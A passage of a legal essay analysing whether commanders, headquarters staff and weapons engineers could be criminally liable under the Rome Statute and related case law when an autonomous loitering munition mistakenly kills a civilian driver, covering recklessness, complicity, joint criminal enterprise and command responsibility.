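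Bo concludes, however, that even the lower standard would not be met in most situations involving semi-autonomous weapons or AI that helps people choose targets. Recklessness still requires someone to be aware of a risk, and working with the machine changes what people perceive. It is doubtful, for instance, that the Patriot crew in Kuwait consciously accepted a risk of killing allied airmen.

Bo's argument about awareness is weaker for the munition in the valley. The commander has days to read the manual and doesn't rely on a screen that could mislead them. Anyone who approves a documented error rate is clearly aware of the risk. Lowering the standard would therefore make more difference for fully autonomous weapons than for the systems she examined, at least where somebody has measured and documented the risk.

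There are serious objections to reading recklessness into the present law. Article 22 of the Statute requires judges to construe crimes strictly and to resolve ambiguity in favour of the accused, and the phrase "will occur" is fairly clear. Jens Ohlin, an American scholar of criminal law, raised a different objection in "Targeting and the Concept of Intent" (2013). IHL separates attacking civilians, which is always forbidden, from causing them incidental harm, which is often lawful even when the attacker foresees it. If accepting a risk to civilians counted as intending to attack them, commanders who had correctly applied the proportionality rule could look like deliberate killers.

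Ohlin's objection leaves room for a separate crime of recklessly attacking civilians, with its own name and a lighter sentence, and he favoured a solution of this kind. In a chapter of a 2016 book on autonomous weapons, Neha Jain considered recklessness or negligence a more promising basis than intent or knowledge for blaming the people behind such weapons. Rebecca Crootof, by contrast, expected autonomous weapons to cause serious violations that nobody had committed intentionally or recklessly, and proposed in "War Torts" (2016) that states should pay for them.

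A separate crime seems the best of these options when the commander knew the weapon's error rate. The law would have to specify when a risk is unjustified, and courts could judge this by asking whether the commander took easy precautions. Shortening the mission is often an easy precaution, and a commander who refuses to do it for no military reason is clearly taking an unjustified risk. Saxon (2016), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems, Human Dignity and International Law*, warns against stretching criminal law beyond what is fair to the accused. That warning applies more strongly to punishing negligence than to punishing someone who knew the error rate.

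Kevin Jon Heller defended autonomous weapons in a 2023 article. Bo's reply, *Countering the Humans vs AWS Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* (2025), disputes both the claim that these weapons will be far more accurate than people and the idea that mistakes in war must always leave a gap in accountability. Their disagreement about accuracy has little bearing on the liability of a commander who knew that a particular weapon was dangerous in a particular place.

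The ICC's prosecutor has not asked for a new standard. In March 2025, the ICC Office of the Prosecutor published a draft policy on cyber-enabled crimes that described the Statute as "technology-neutral". The NUS Centre for International Law in Singapore reports that, under the draft, cases in which AI results in international crimes would follow the same principles as any other, including the mental element. It also cites a scholar named Carpenter, who thought this did too little for cases in which AI leaves no responsible human. The *Position Paper* by a working group of the ICC's bar association (ICCBA) welcomed the draft's inclusion of AI-facilitated conduct and recommended improvements.

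The final policy appeared on 3 December 2025. According to the American Society of International Law, it recognises that AI could facilitate international crimes and that the office needs to understand how autonomous systems affect responsibility. There is no sign that it lowers the standard.

A passage on companies may matter more to engineers. In the extract reproduced in *International Criminal Court explains how it will investigate and prosecute* (2025), the prosecutor's office promises to investigate crimes equally when people commit them in the course of business. The court cannot try a company, but the office may contact a corporate officer or employee to make them aware of their alleged involvement. An engineer contacted about crane lorries could hardly claim ignorance of later strikes. However, the policy covers crimes that people commit or facilitate by cyber means, and it is uncertain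 whether recognition software inside a munition would count.

### Does knowing the total count as knowledge?

Suppose the headquarters staff approve the munition for 100 six-hour missions over valleys like this one, knowing that it will strike one civilian vehicle in 1,000. No commander knows on any given day that a driver will die, but by the earlier calculation the staff can be almost certain that drivers will die over the campaign. Read literally, "aware that it will occur in the ordinary course of events" describes the staff rather well.

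In "Statistical Knowledge Deconstructed" (2012), the American law professor Kenneth Simons argued that knowing an activity will harm some people is usually much less culpable than knowing that a particular act will harm a particular person, and often not culpable at all. For example, a developer who plans a very large building may know from industry figures that some workers will die during construction. American law on compensation draws a similar line. The Restatement (Third) of Torts, an influential summary by the American Law Institute, recommends treating near-certain harm as intentional only if the victim is a particular person or belongs to a small group in a confined area.

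The difference cannot be that the staff do not know the victims' names, since someone who leaves a bomb in a railway station doesn't know them either and clearly kills knowingly. A better explanation is that the total number of deaths depends on how much people do as well as on how dangerous it is. If knowledge depended on the total, an army that flew one mission with munitions that wrongly match three civilian vehicles in 1,000 would lack knowledge, because it would have a 59% chance of killing a driver. An army with software three times as accurate would have knowledge if it flew 100 missions. By the same reasoning, a bus company that ran for long enough would kill knowingly, however carefully it trained its drivers.

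The definition of the crimes supports the same conclusion. The Statute punishes directing or launching an attack, and the staff's approval covers 100 attacks, each with a commander who can shorten the mission, move it or refuse it. If every engagement is an attack that begins at activation, as the ICRC holds, harm is nearly certain over the whole campaign but not in any single attack.

The case is different if one officer releases 100 munitions over 100 valleys with a single command. No one else's decision comes between that act and its results, and it will almost certainly kill about 30 drivers. The officer's knowledge of the total should count here, because there is no smaller act whose outcome is uncertain. A staff that spreads the launches over 100 days receives reports of dead drivers and can stop, but a single release leaves no such chance. This is a reason to treat the same deaths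 differently, though some people will find the distinction arbitrary.

Even the single release may not be a war crime. If three radars pass through each valley and the munitions hit them all, the army destroys 300 radars and kills about 30 drivers. A prosecutor would struggle to show that these deaths were clearly excessive, because combining the missions adds up the military advantage as well as the deaths. If there were only one radar in every ten valleys, the army would kill about three drivers for each radar, and an officer who knew both figures would have much more to justify. The ratio of drivers killed to radars destroyed is the same for one mission as for 100, and it is a better guide to the wrong than the total number of deaths.

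So knowledge about totals is a poor substitute for recklessness. If headquarters was wrong to approve the 100 missions, the reason is that it accepted a risk the operation did not justify. Virtual certainty about the total does not establish whether the risk was justified.

### The three cases

In the known-defect case, whether a civilian death is virtually certain depends on two facts that different people know. Suppose the software mistakes every lorry with a folded crane for a radar. If one civilian vehicle in 5,000 (the nationwide figure used earlier) is such a lorry, a mission that meets 300 vehicles has about a 6% chance of striking at least one. If a building site in the valley raises the share to one in 50, the chance is 99.8%. The chief engineer knows about the defect but has never heard of the valley. The commander may know about the building site but not the defect. Neither is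 aware that a civilian will die in the ordinary course of events, so neither commits the ICC's crime.

If the engineer had passed on the test report, a commander who knew about the building site and launched anyway would probably have met the standard in Article 30. Her silence therefore endangered the drivers and also kept the commander within the law. Under the Galić test her state of mind looks reckless, but she would argue that she attacked nobody and that her work had no link to the war.

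If everyone involved knew the error rate, a 26% risk is not enough to convict any of them under the Rome Statute. A national court that followed Galić would have to decide whether the risk was justified, which depends more on where the weapon searched than on its software. The case for conviction is strongest when the weapon spent six hours searching over a busy road that an officer could easily have excluded. The prosecutor should then look at whoever left the road in the search area, as well as the person who launched the weapon. The same error rate over an empty plateau would not raise the question of a crime.

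Where the behaviour was unforeseen, nobody has the mental element under any of these legal tests. Even the "should have been aware" standard does not cover the testers or the commander, because the tests with crane lorries had given them every reason to think that the software rejected such vehicles.

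## Can an engineer be an accomplice to a later war crime?

The Rome Statute's attack crimes fit the chief engineer badly, because she attacked nobody and probably did her work in peacetime. A prosecutor might do better by arguing complicity, which means that she helped someone else commit a crime. Lawyers call the helper an accomplice or accessory, and the person she helps the principal. Complicity suits people who act early and from a distance, such as a dealer who sells a gun to a murderer and is abroad when he fires it.

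Article 25 of the Rome Statute lists the ways a person can be responsible for a crime. Paragraph 3(a) covers committing a crime, "whether as an individual, jointly with another or through another person". Paragraph 3(b) covers ordering or inducing a crime, 3(c) covers aiding one, including by providing the means, and 3(d) covers contributing to a crime by a group with a common purpose. Engineers who build a weapon provide the means, so 3(c) looks like the natural charge.

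### Whose crime would it be?

A court can convict an accomplice without having tried the principal, or even knowing his name, but it must be satisfied that somebody committed the crime. Winter (2021), in *The Accountability of Software Developers for War Crimes Involving Autonomous Weapons*, calls this requirement a potential break in the chain of responsibility. If the case against the person who deployed the weapon fails, so does the case against the developer.

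In the valley, the obvious principal is the commander, who in the known-defect case did not know that the software confused crane lorries with radar vehicles. If the commander lacked the mental element, there was no war crime, and the chief engineer cannot have assisted one. Crootof's *War Torts* (2016) gives larger-scale examples of apparent war crimes that might have no guilty principal, such as an autonomous weapon sinking a cruise ship or destroying a village.

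As Gaeta argued, the person who uses an autonomous weapon carries out the attack. If a commander launches one over a market in order to kill shoppers, he is a principal who intends the crime, and an engineer who knowingly helped him is an accomplice in the ordinary way. Jindan-Karena Mann (2019), on the legal blog Rethinking SLIC, therefore goes too far in arguing that there may never be an underlying crime because the weapon is the primary perpetrator and a machine cannot form an intent. The difficulty for prosecutors arises when the user is innocent, as it would with a defective rifle.

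Perpetration "through another person" does not easily fit a munition, which has no will and is not a person. The Statute does not require the other person to be criminally responsible, but Mann points out that the International Criminal Court (ICC) justifies this form of liability by the control that the person in the background has over the will of the person who acts. This matters less than it might seem, because someone who kills with a tool commits the crime as an individual, whether the tool is a knife or a loitering munition.

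An engineer who trained the software to treat school buses as radars would also be acting through the commander, who is certainly a person. Winter thinks the provision would work against such "puppet masters", but expects few cases, because developers have little to gain from sabotage and their colleagues would probably notice it. The provision does not apply to the chief engineer, because she did not want anything like this to happen.

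English courts have been more willing to convict the person behind an innocent user. In *R v Millward* (1994), a farmer told an employee to tow a trailer on a main road behind a tractor with a badly maintained hitch. The trailer came loose and killed a passenger in a car. The jury acquitted the driver of causing death by reckless driving but convicted the farmer of procuring the offence. The Court of Appeal upheld the farmer's conviction because the driver had done the forbidden act and the farmer had the guilty mind.

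This case is very close to the known defect. In both, a superior is to blame for a dangerous machine whose user does not know about the danger. Two differences favour the chief engineer. The farmer gave the order to drive, whereas she only stayed silent. And recklessness was enough for the English offence, while an ICC prosecutor would have to prove that she meant a civilian to be attacked or knew that it would happen.

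### The Zyklon B case

In the first week of March 1946, a British military court in Hamburg tried three civilians for supplying the means of murder. Bruno Tesch owned Tesch and Stabenow, a firm that sold gas for killing lice and taught people how to use it. Its main product was Zyklon B, which was almost pure prussic acid. The SS bought it and used it to murder prisoners at Auschwitz and other camps. Karl Weinbacher ran the firm whenever Tesch was travelling, up to 200 days a year. Joachim Drosihn was the senior gassing technician.

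The prosecutor charged all three with supplying the gas "well knowing" that the SS would use it to kill Allied nationals. Tesch's lawyer replied that selling a product with legitimate uses was not a war crime, and that the SS could have used the whole supply on vermin. So the trial was mostly about what the men knew. According to the official law report, *The Zyklon B Case*, a former bookkeeper testified that in 1942 he had found a travel report in the firm's files in which Tesch recorded being told of a proposal to kill Jews with prussic acid. Tesch wrote that he had suggested the method the firm used on vermin and had agreed to train the SS men. A stenographer remembered Tesch telling her, apparently in shock, that people were being gassed.

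The prosecution had no such evidence against Weinbacher. It argued that he must have known what Tesch knew, since he ran the firm alone for much of the year and had access to all the books and travel reports. By early 1944 nearly two tons of gas a month were going to Auschwitz. The judge advocate, the lawyer who advised the court, asked its members whether a man who earned a commission on profits was likely to keep watching the figures for one of the firm's less profitable activities.

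The court convicted Tesch and Weinbacher, who were both hanged, and acquitted Drosihn. It gave no reasoned judgment, but the judge advocate had stressed Drosihn's subordinate position to its members and asked whether any evidence showed that he could influence or prevent the supply of gas to Auschwitz. If he had no such power, he was not guilty, whatever he knew about what the SS did with the gas. Drosihn had told the court that he never instructed the SS. According to an exhibition text from Lernwerkstatt Neuengamme (2017), a German educational project, he had taught courses for them and visited several camps, but nobody could prove that he influenced the sales. After the acquittal he returned to the firm as a partner.

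A technician's knowledge was therefore not enough to convict him without some power over what the firm did. Among the people who worked on the munition, the tester who wrote the report on crane lorries is in the safest position. She knew about the danger, passed it on, and could do little else. The bookkeeper who read Tesch's travel report also knew, and nobody charged him. Weinbacher's conviction is more worrying for managers. A director who sees the sales figures and the reports of dead drivers every month is unlikely to convince a court that he never connected them.

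The chief engineer falls between Drosihn and Weinbacher. She may have no say over which armies buy the munition, but she could raise the threshold, add recordings or write to the customer, while Drosihn could not make the gas any less deadly to prisoners. A court that applied the test of power to engineers should ask what they could have changed about the weapon as well as about its sale.

The comparison also fails because the users' intentions differed. The SS intended murder and used the gas to commit it, so Tesch was an accomplice to their crime. The army in the valley intended to destroy radars, and the munition killed the driver contrary to that intention. The chief engineer may therefore have caused a death without anyone having committed a crime.

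### Must the helper want the crime?

On the view taken in *National Coal Board v Gamble* (1958), an English case, knowledge of the crime is enough to make a supplier an accomplice, even if he does not care whether it happens. A weighbridge operator at a colliery saw that a lorry was nearly four tons overweight and told the driver, who said he would risk it. The operator gave the driver his ticket, and the court upheld the Coal Board's conviction for aiding the offence. One of the judges, Patrick Devlin, observed that a man who sells a gun for a murder can be guilty even if he is interested only in the profit.

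The United Nations tribunal for the former Yugoslavia took the same position on the mental element. The helper had to know that her acts assisted the crime and know its essential features, including the principal's state of mind, but she did not have to share his intention. Her help also had to have a substantial effect on the crime.

The dispute over "specific direction" was about whether the help also had to be aimed at the crime. Momčilo Perišić, the chief of the Yugoslav army's general staff, sent officers and equipment to the Bosnian Serb army during its siege of Sarajevo and its 1995 massacre at Srebrenica. The trial judges sentenced him to 27 years. In February 2013 the Appeals Chamber acquitted him because the Bosnian Serb army also fought lawfully, and the prosecution had not proved that he specifically directed his aid towards its crimes.

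Seven months later, the appeal judges of the Special Court for Sierra Leone rejected that requirement. They upheld the conviction and 50-year sentence of Charles Taylor, the former president of Liberia, who had supplied arms to rebels notorious for atrocities against civilians. Under that court's law, it was enough for a helper to be aware of a substantial likelihood that the help would assist a crime. In January 2014, a different panel of appeal judges at the Yugoslavia tribunal held, in the case of Nikola Šainović and others, that specific direction was not an element of aiding and abetting, but Perišić's acquittal stood.

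If the Perišić rule had survived, arms companies and their engineers would have been almost immune, because nearly any weapon can serve a lawful war effort. Winter still relies on the older wording, quoting a 1999 judgment of the Yugoslavia tribunal in which an aider's acts are "specifically directed" to assist a certain crime. He concludes that this excludes most or all software developers from liability. The tribunal had abandoned that reading seven years before his article, so he dismisses aiding and abetting too early.

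The ICC sets a different obstacle, because Article 25(3)(c) applies only to someone who assists "for the purpose of facilitating" the crime. In 2016, ICC trial judges in a case about bribed witnesses held that knowledge is not enough and that the helper must aim to facilitate the offence. Some lawyers would still infer the purpose from a supplier's decision to continue once he knows what his customer is doing. If the judges' reading is right, even Tesch might have had a defence, since he could have said that he wanted to sell gas and did not care how the SS used it. An engineer who wants her munition to hit radars and regrets every lorry it hits is much further from having such a purpose.

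Paragraph 3(d) is more promising for prosecutors, because the contributor may either aim to further the group's criminal purpose or act "in the knowledge of the intention of the group to commit the crime". The ICC convicted Germain Katanga under it in 2014 for his part in an attack on the Congolese village of Bogoro, mainly for helping to supply the attackers with weapons. Scharf and Bazzy (2026), in *Criminal Accountability for AI-Generated War Crimes*, see this as a balanced model for AI, since it punishes conscious participation in a system with foreseeable criminal outcomes. They would extend it by treating AI systems as "digital co-perpetrators", so that people who knowingly rely on them in ways that make unlawful outcomes more likely could be accessories. Their main example is Lavender, an Israeli system that recommended people as targets. Its use became widespread when its accuracy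 reached 90%, which still left one identification in ten wrong.

Justice in Conflict draws nearly the opposite lesson from the same case, reading it as one in which the ICC refused to base liability on foreseeing or accepting a risk. That reading is closer to the text. Katanga knew that the militia meant to attack the civilians of Bogoro. A company that knows its munition has a 10% error rate knows about a risk, but not about anyone's intention to commit a crime. Calling the software a co-perpetrator does not change this, because software has no intentions for the company to know about.

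National courts can be less demanding. Dutch law, for example, treats knowingly accepting a considerable chance of a result as intent. Frans van Anraat, a Dutch trader, sold Iraq thousands of tons of a chemical that its government turned into mustard gas. In 2007 a Dutch appeal court sentenced him to 17 years for complicity in war crimes, a term the Supreme Court later shortened slightly. In 2017 another Dutch court convicted the timber dealer Guus Kouwenhoven of complicity in war crimes by Taylor's forces, to whom he had supplied weapons. But both men were traders who dealt with notorious customers during a war, and neither case depended on a fault in the product. An engineer whose weapon performs badly for an army that is trying to obey the law is much less likely to be prosecuted.

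### When a plan leads to further crimes

The Yugoslavia tribunal used a doctrine called joint criminal enterprise to hold members of a group with a shared criminal plan responsible for each other's crimes, including some they had not agreed to. Duško Tadić belonged to an armed group that attacked the Bosnian village of Jaskići in June 1992, where five men were found shot dead. Nobody proved that he had killed them, but the Appeals Chamber convicted him in 1999 because the killings were "a natural and foreseeable consequence" of the plan to drive non-Serbs out of the region. The doctrine also required that he had been aware of the risk and willingly taken it.

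Winter wants to apply this extended form of the doctrine to software developers. It would help prosecutors because an act that is lawful in itself, such as writing code, can count as participation, and the developer need only have foreseen the further crime as a possibility. He would limit it to people who made a significant contribution, and he expects courts to find awareness more easily in developers who worked on target recognition than in those who worked on navigation.

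Winter suggests that a military developer whose recognition code ends up in a weapon that kills a civilian could be liable under the doctrine, but his own first criterion is that the shared plan must itself be criminal. A plan to destroy enemy radars with a loitering munition is lawful. The driver's death may have been a foreseeable consequence of it, but that does not make the plan criminal. The developer could be liable under the doctrine only if she was already taking part in some other plan that was criminal, such as an operation to clear a region of its inhabitants. There would then be a real case against her, but it would have little to do with the software's mistakes.

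Winter also defends the low mental threshold for joint criminal enterprise by describing aiding and abetting as the more serious form of guilt, but the tribunals treated it as the less serious one. They regarded members of a joint criminal enterprise as having committed the crime, and generally gave aiders lower sentences. Joint criminal enterprise therefore required less awareness for a more serious form of guilt, which is one reason the doctrine is unpopular.

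Scharf and Bazzy reject the extended form of joint criminal enterprise for autonomous systems. They note that the tribunal for the Khmer Rouge's crimes in Cambodia held that customary law did not recognise this form in 1975, and that the ICC has never applied it. They describe its mental element as negligence, which understates the requirement, because the prosecution must prove that the accused actually saw the risk.

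English law had a similar rule until *R v Jogee* in 2016, and the Tadić judges cited English cases among their national examples. Ameen Jogee had shouted encouragement outside a house while his friend Mohammed Hirsi stabbed a man to death inside. Under the old rule, the jury could convict Jogee of murder if he had foreseen that Hirsi might kill with the intent required for murder. The Supreme Court held that the courts had been wrong to adopt this rule in 1984. A jury may infer from foresight that the accomplice intended to assist, but foresight is not a substitute for that intention. A second jury convicted Jogee of manslaughter.

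Australia's highest court declined to follow *Jogee* later that year, but the case is still persuasive about engineers. If the chief engineer foresaw that the munition would hit crane lorries, that is some evidence that she intended it, but everything else about her position suggests she did not. She gained nothing from the deaths, and her employer would have preferred a weapon without the defect.

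### Work finished before the war

A war crime needs a link to an armed conflict. The Yugoslavia tribunal's appeal judges ruled in 2002 that the conflict must at least have played a substantial part in the offender's ability or decision to commit the crime, in how he committed it or in the purpose behind it. They were hearing the appeal of Dragoljub Kunarac, a Bosnian Serb soldier convicted of rape and enslavement in the town of Foča.

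Peacetime design is a serious obstacle to convicting someone of committing a war crime themselves, as Gaeta and Mann both argue. In *Are Programmers in or out of Control?*, Bo replies that programmers sometimes write or update software during a war. For cases where they don't, Bo relies on their continuing control over the weapon.

Complicity makes the argument from control largely unnecessary, because it is the principal's crime that must be linked to an armed conflict, and a commander's launch of a munition at an enemy's air defences plainly is. The tribunals accepted that an accomplice may help before the crime, so an engineer's peacetime work could count. But an accomplice must know the essential features of the crime, and the earlier the engineer did the work, the less she can have known about them. Two years beforehand, there was no war, no commander and no plan.

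Old conduct may also fall outside a court's jurisdiction. The United Nations tribunal for Rwanda could try only crimes committed in 1994. Ferdinand Nahimana had helped to found a radio station that broadcast hatred against Tutsi, and much of the prosecution's evidence against him and two other media figures concerned earlier years. In 2007 the appeal judges held that the accused's own acts or omissions, and the intent behind them, had to fall in 1994, as did the crime itself. Earlier material could serve only as evidence, for instance of later intent.

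The ICC is not bound by that ruling. If it followed the same approach, engineers could escape liability when a state accepts the court's jurisdiction only after they have finished their work, perhaps because a war has begun. This would protect the engineer who set the threshold, but not necessarily the chief engineer, who stayed silent until the day of the strike. Her silence counts as assistance only if she had a legal duty to speak. The tribunals convicted people of aiding by omission where the law already obliged them to act, as it obliges an officer to protect prisoners. It is not obvious that international law obliges a civilian engineer to report a defect to a foreign army.

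### How much control do developers have?

Tim McFarland and Tim McCormack opened much of the debate about developers with their 2014 article "Mind the Gap". As Winter quotes them, they argued that as a weapon operates more autonomously, control shifts from the operator in the field to the developers of its software. They compared developers with the suppliers of Zyklon B, but worried that so many teams across different organisations would work on a weapon that it might be too difficult to establish who had contributed what.

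Bo agrees with them that programmers can control a weapon's specific behaviour as well as its general range, but sets complicity aside and asks when a programmer could be the principal. The programmer must have been able to understand and foresee the risk, and must have had the job of preventing it. A badly designed algorithm could therefore be attributable to the programmer, but mislabelled data supplied by others or an enemy's unforeseeable change of tactics probably could not. Bo adds that negligence is not enough for a war crime, and that if recklessness were not enough either, programmers would not be responsible in most of the cases that people expect.

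These conditions assign responsibility among a weapons company's staff more fairly than blaming everyone who worked on the code. They work well for the chief engineer, whose job included reading the test report. Bo is perhaps too lenient towards the person who chose the data. If an engineer knows that her recordings contain almost no crane lorries, it should not matter that another firm labelled them.

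Winter sorts developers mainly by where they work. He would presume that programmers in the armed forces foresee violations and that ordinary commercial programmers do not, with no presumption either way for defence contractors. The first presumption could not operate at the ICC, because Article 67 of the Statute protects the accused from having to rebut anything. That presumption is also crude, since a soldier who maintains fuel-monitoring software may know less about the munition's mistakes than a contractor who tested it. Winter makes a better proposal about evidence, which is that weapons would carry recorders, and governments and companies would keep lists of everyone who worked on the software and what they did.

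These disagreements about doctrine rest on a factual disagreement about how predictable autonomous weapons are. Winter expects them to be about as predictable as soldiers, so that developers can usually foresee violations. Mann expects learning software to behave unpredictably, in which case an accessory would lack the knowledge the law requires. Neither can be right about every weapon. Where a company has tested a weapon thoroughly and kept the results, its engineers know a good deal about how it behaves, and Mann's objection is much weaker.

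Prosecutors have tended to pursue the person closest to the harm, and engineers would be further from it in war than in civilian cases. In March 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, while the safety driver was allegedly watching television on a phone. Bo notes that investigators found failings by both the driver and Uber, which had programmed the system. Prosecutors charged the driver and dropped the investigation of the company.

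### Who could be an accomplice to the driver's death?

In the case of unforeseen behaviour, complicity adds nothing. No principal committed a crime, and the engineers knew of no particular danger.

With the known error rate, the answer depends on which law applies to the commander. Under the Rome Statute, a 26% chance of killing a driver during a mission is too low to make the commander guilty, and without a guilty commander there can be no accomplices. Under the looser Galić test, a commander who sent the munition over a busy road for six hours might be guilty. Headquarters staff who proposed that route, knowing that he understood the risk and had no good reason to take it, could then be accomplices. The company would be harder to hold liable, because it can know the munition's error rate without knowing where an army will fly it. But if its engineers receive the mission data, see the army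 searching crowded roads week after week, and go on supplying updates that keep the munition flying there, they look more like Weinbacher, who, according to the prosecution, knew how much gas the SS was receiving. A court using the tribunals' knowledge standard could convict them, but the ICC would still have to find a criminal purpose under paragraph 3(c), or a group that intended the crime under 3(d).

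In the case of the known defect, the chief engineer told nobody, so the commander was innocent and there was no crime for the engineer to assist. If she had sent the test report to the army, a commander who knew about the building site and launched anyway would probably have been guilty. Only then could she have been an accomplice, for supplying the weapon and perhaps for continuing to maintain it. But her warning would almost certainly protect her from liability, because it would show that she did not want the crime and had tried to prevent it. Complicity is the wrong way to punish concealment, because hiding a defect removes the guilty principal on whom an accomplice's liability depends.

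## Is a commander responsible for a weapon as for a subordinate?

Command responsibility, like complicity, holds people liable for what others do. A superior who fails to prevent or punish subordinates' crimes can be guilty without having ordered or encouraged them, like a colonel who learns that his soldiers are robbing a town and leaves them there. Like such soldiers, a loitering munition operates out of its commander's sight and under general instructions. *Autonomous Cyber Weapons and Command Responsibility* (Buchan and Tsagourias, 2020) therefore proposes treating some autonomous weapons as subordinates. The proposal matters for the lorry driver because the ICC's attack crimes require awareness, while command responsibility can cover what a commander merely should have known.

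### What a prosecutor has to prove

Article 87 of Additional Protocol I obliges commanders to prevent breaches of IHL by the forces under their command and "other persons under their control", and to act against people who commit them. Under Article 86, a subordinate's breach does not excuse superiors who failed to do everything feasible to prevent or repress it when they knew, or had information that should have enabled them to conclude, that it was happening or about to happen.

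At the ICC, Article 28 of the Rome Statute requires that the accused had effective control over the subordinates, meaning the practical ability to prevent or punish their crimes. The subordinates must have committed crimes, and the accused must have known or had reason to find out, and failed to take "all necessary and reasonable measures" in response. The crimes must also have resulted from the accused's failure to exercise proper control, although the judges in Bemba's case disagreed about how close that connection has to be.

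The United Nations tribunals for Yugoslavia and Rwanda convicted superiors who "had reason to know" of the crimes. In 2001, appeal judges at the Yugoslavia tribunal explained that the superior must have had information available that put him on notice. The information could be quite general, and he had no duty to look for it. Under Article 28 of the Rome Statute, a military commander can instead be liable if he "should have known", which the judges who sent Bemba to trial in 2009 read as an active duty to find out what the troops were doing. Buchan and Tsagourias conclude that the standard is negligence. The Statute sets a more lenient standard for civilian superiors, who must have known or "consciously disregarded information which clearly indicated" the crimes.

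In the known-defect case, the commander had no reason to know about the defect, but a court might find that the commander should have asked for the test report. But the "reason to know" and "should have known" standards both concern subordinates' crimes, and no soldier committed a crime in the valley. Treating the munition as the subordinate would remove that obstacle.

### The case for treating weapons like soldiers

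Buchan and Tsagourias wrote about programs that attack computer networks, but their reasoning also applies to the munition. Their best example is Stuxnet, the computer worm that wrecked centrifuges at Iran's Natanz nuclear site. Natanz had no internet connection, so the operators could not communicate with the worm once it was inside.

They argue that the relationship between a commander and an autonomous weapon "resembles and replicates" the one between a commander and soldiers. A commander can give the weapon orders, limit its area and targets, monitor it, and withdraw or replace it. Whether this gives the commander effective control depends on the programming and on how far people can supervise and override the weapon. Without any communication with the weapon, control becomes doubtful, and a court would have to decide on the facts.

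A weapon cannot form a criminal intention, but Buchan and Tsagourias think a wrongful act is enough for command responsibility to apply. In their view, command responsibility punishes the commander's own neglect, so it may not matter whether the subordinate was guilty. If a mentally impaired soldier kills civilians, the soldier may not be guilty, yet the commander who let it happen can still be liable. In the 2005 case of Sefer Halilović, a Bosnian army commander, trial judges at the Yugoslavia tribunal held that a commander answers for failing to act, not for the subordinate's crime as if it were the commander's own.

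Their version would demand a lot of commanders. Poor technical knowledge would be no excuse, and mistakes in training, a technical report or even a news story about a defect could put a commander on notice. A reasonable commander, they write, would not deploy an untested weapon, or one whose behaviour could not be reliably predicted in the environment where it would be used.

Programmers fit the scheme less easily. Those inside the chain of command support the commander and have no effective control of their own. A programmer outside it might, in exceptional cases, count as a joint commander if she made the final programming decisions and the operational commander relied on them without question. Buchan and Tsagourias exclude manufacturers, developers and the officials who approve weapons for military use, so even this broad proposal would probably not cover the chief engineer.

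### Why a weapon is not a subordinate

Spadaro (2023), in *A Weapon is No Subordinate*, argues that effective control is a relationship between people. Courts look for evidence of it in powers such as promotion and discipline, which make no sense for a machine. Commanders also choose where and when to use ordinary weapons such as howitzers, and this does not make those weapons subordinates. She cites a study in which staff at the Dutch Ministry of Defence attributed more agency to an autonomous weapon than to a human-operated drone, but that perception does not change the weapon's legal status.

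She also points out that a commander cannot punish a weapon or refer it to prosecutors. Effective control means being able to carry out those duties, so the commander lacks it. Buchan and Tsagourias have a partial answer, because the ICC's trial judges defined "repress" broadly enough to include restraining someone. Withdrawing a faulty munition might therefore count as repressing its strikes, though there would still be nobody to prosecute.

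Spadaro's more serious objection is that the weapon commits no crime. The impaired soldier has an excuse that applies in exceptional circumstances, whereas no machine can ever have the required mental element. This matters especially for attacks. If a guard shoots a prisoner, the killing looks criminal before anyone has examined the guard's state of mind. A missile strike on a house may be a war crime, a lawful attack with civilian casualties or an accident, often depending on what someone knew or intended. If the strike on the lorry counted as a crime regardless of anyone's knowledge or intent, so would many honest mistakes.

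Under the analogy, the commander is also a supervisor, but, as Gaeta argued, whoever uses an autonomous weapon in an attack carries out that attack. Buchan and Tsagourias accept that direct responsibility takes precedence when a court can establish it, so their extension of the doctrine to weapons matters mainly when the commander lacked the mental element for the crime. It would then punish negligent use of a weapon under the name of command responsibility. Spadaro thinks this would conflict with the principle of no punishment without fault. A state that wants to punish such negligence would do better to define it explicitly as an offence with a proportionate penalty.

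### Superiors of the people who set up the weapon

The doctrine still applies when a human subordinate commits a crime with the weapon. Suppose a brigade commander supervises the officer who launches the munition in the valley. The first strike on a crane lorry is probably not a crime, because the launching officer did not know about the defect. Investigators then discover the cause, and both officers read the report and know about the building site. If the junior officer launches again with the same settings, a civilian death is almost certain (99.8% by the earlier calculation), and the launch may well be a war crime. A brigade commander who lets it happen is liable as a superior.

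Spadaro says this change comes after a first malfunction, when the superior may have to suspend the weapon's use until engineers have corrected it. Command responsibility therefore gives senior officers a strong reason to insist on reports of every strike. In Spadaro's view, superiors must also make sure operators understand how a weapon can malfunction and how to deactivate it. Armies can arrange all of this before a war begins.

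The people who configured, tested or certified the weapon can also be subordinates. If a contractor working with the unit lowers the match threshold so that the munition will hit civilian lorries, she commits a crime, and her military superior must stop her if he has effective control over her. A superior can be responsible for subordinates' complicity in a crime, so a manager could be liable for failing to stop engineers who knowingly helped an army to attack a market.

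Courts have convicted civilian superiors. In 2000 the Rwanda tribunal convicted Alfred Musema, the director of a tea factory, partly for failing to prevent or punish his employees' part in massacres. The judges relied on his legal and financial control over them, particularly his power to dismiss them. A director of a weapons company has similar power over its engineers, but the ICC could convict the director only if the crimes also concerned activities under the director's responsibility and control.

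Superior responsibility does not apply in the known-defect case. Spadaro notes that a developer's superior is liable only if a court can ascribe the war crime to the developer, which requires the mental element, a causal link and a connection to the armed conflict. The chief engineer fails at least one of these tests, so a director who read the report with her and told her to keep quiet is not liable as her superior for failing to prevent a crime.

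A further problem arises when officers change jobs between design time and use time. In 2003 the Yugoslavia tribunal's appeal judges held that a commander is not liable for crimes subordinates committed before the commander took over. Buchan and Tsagourias disagree, and would require a new commander who learns of a weapon's past violations to correct or withdraw it. Even under the tribunal's rule, an officer who inherits a dangerous default search area must act to prevent crimes subordinates are about to commit with it.

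### Distance in space and time

Bemba commanded his militia from Congo while it fought in the Central African Republic. In 2016, ICC trial judges convicted him as a commander for his troops' murders, rapes and pillaging there and sentenced him to 18 years. The ICC's *Judgment on the appeal of Mr Jean-Pierre Bemba Gombo* (2018) reversed the conviction by three votes to two, and he went free.

Bemba had reprimanded his troops, set up a commission of inquiry and convened a court-martial that convicted seven soldiers. The trial judges thought these measures inadequate and held that he had mainly wanted to protect the militia's image. The majority replied that such a motive does not make a measure unreasonable. It also found that the trial judges had paid too little attention to the difficulty of investigating in a foreign country.

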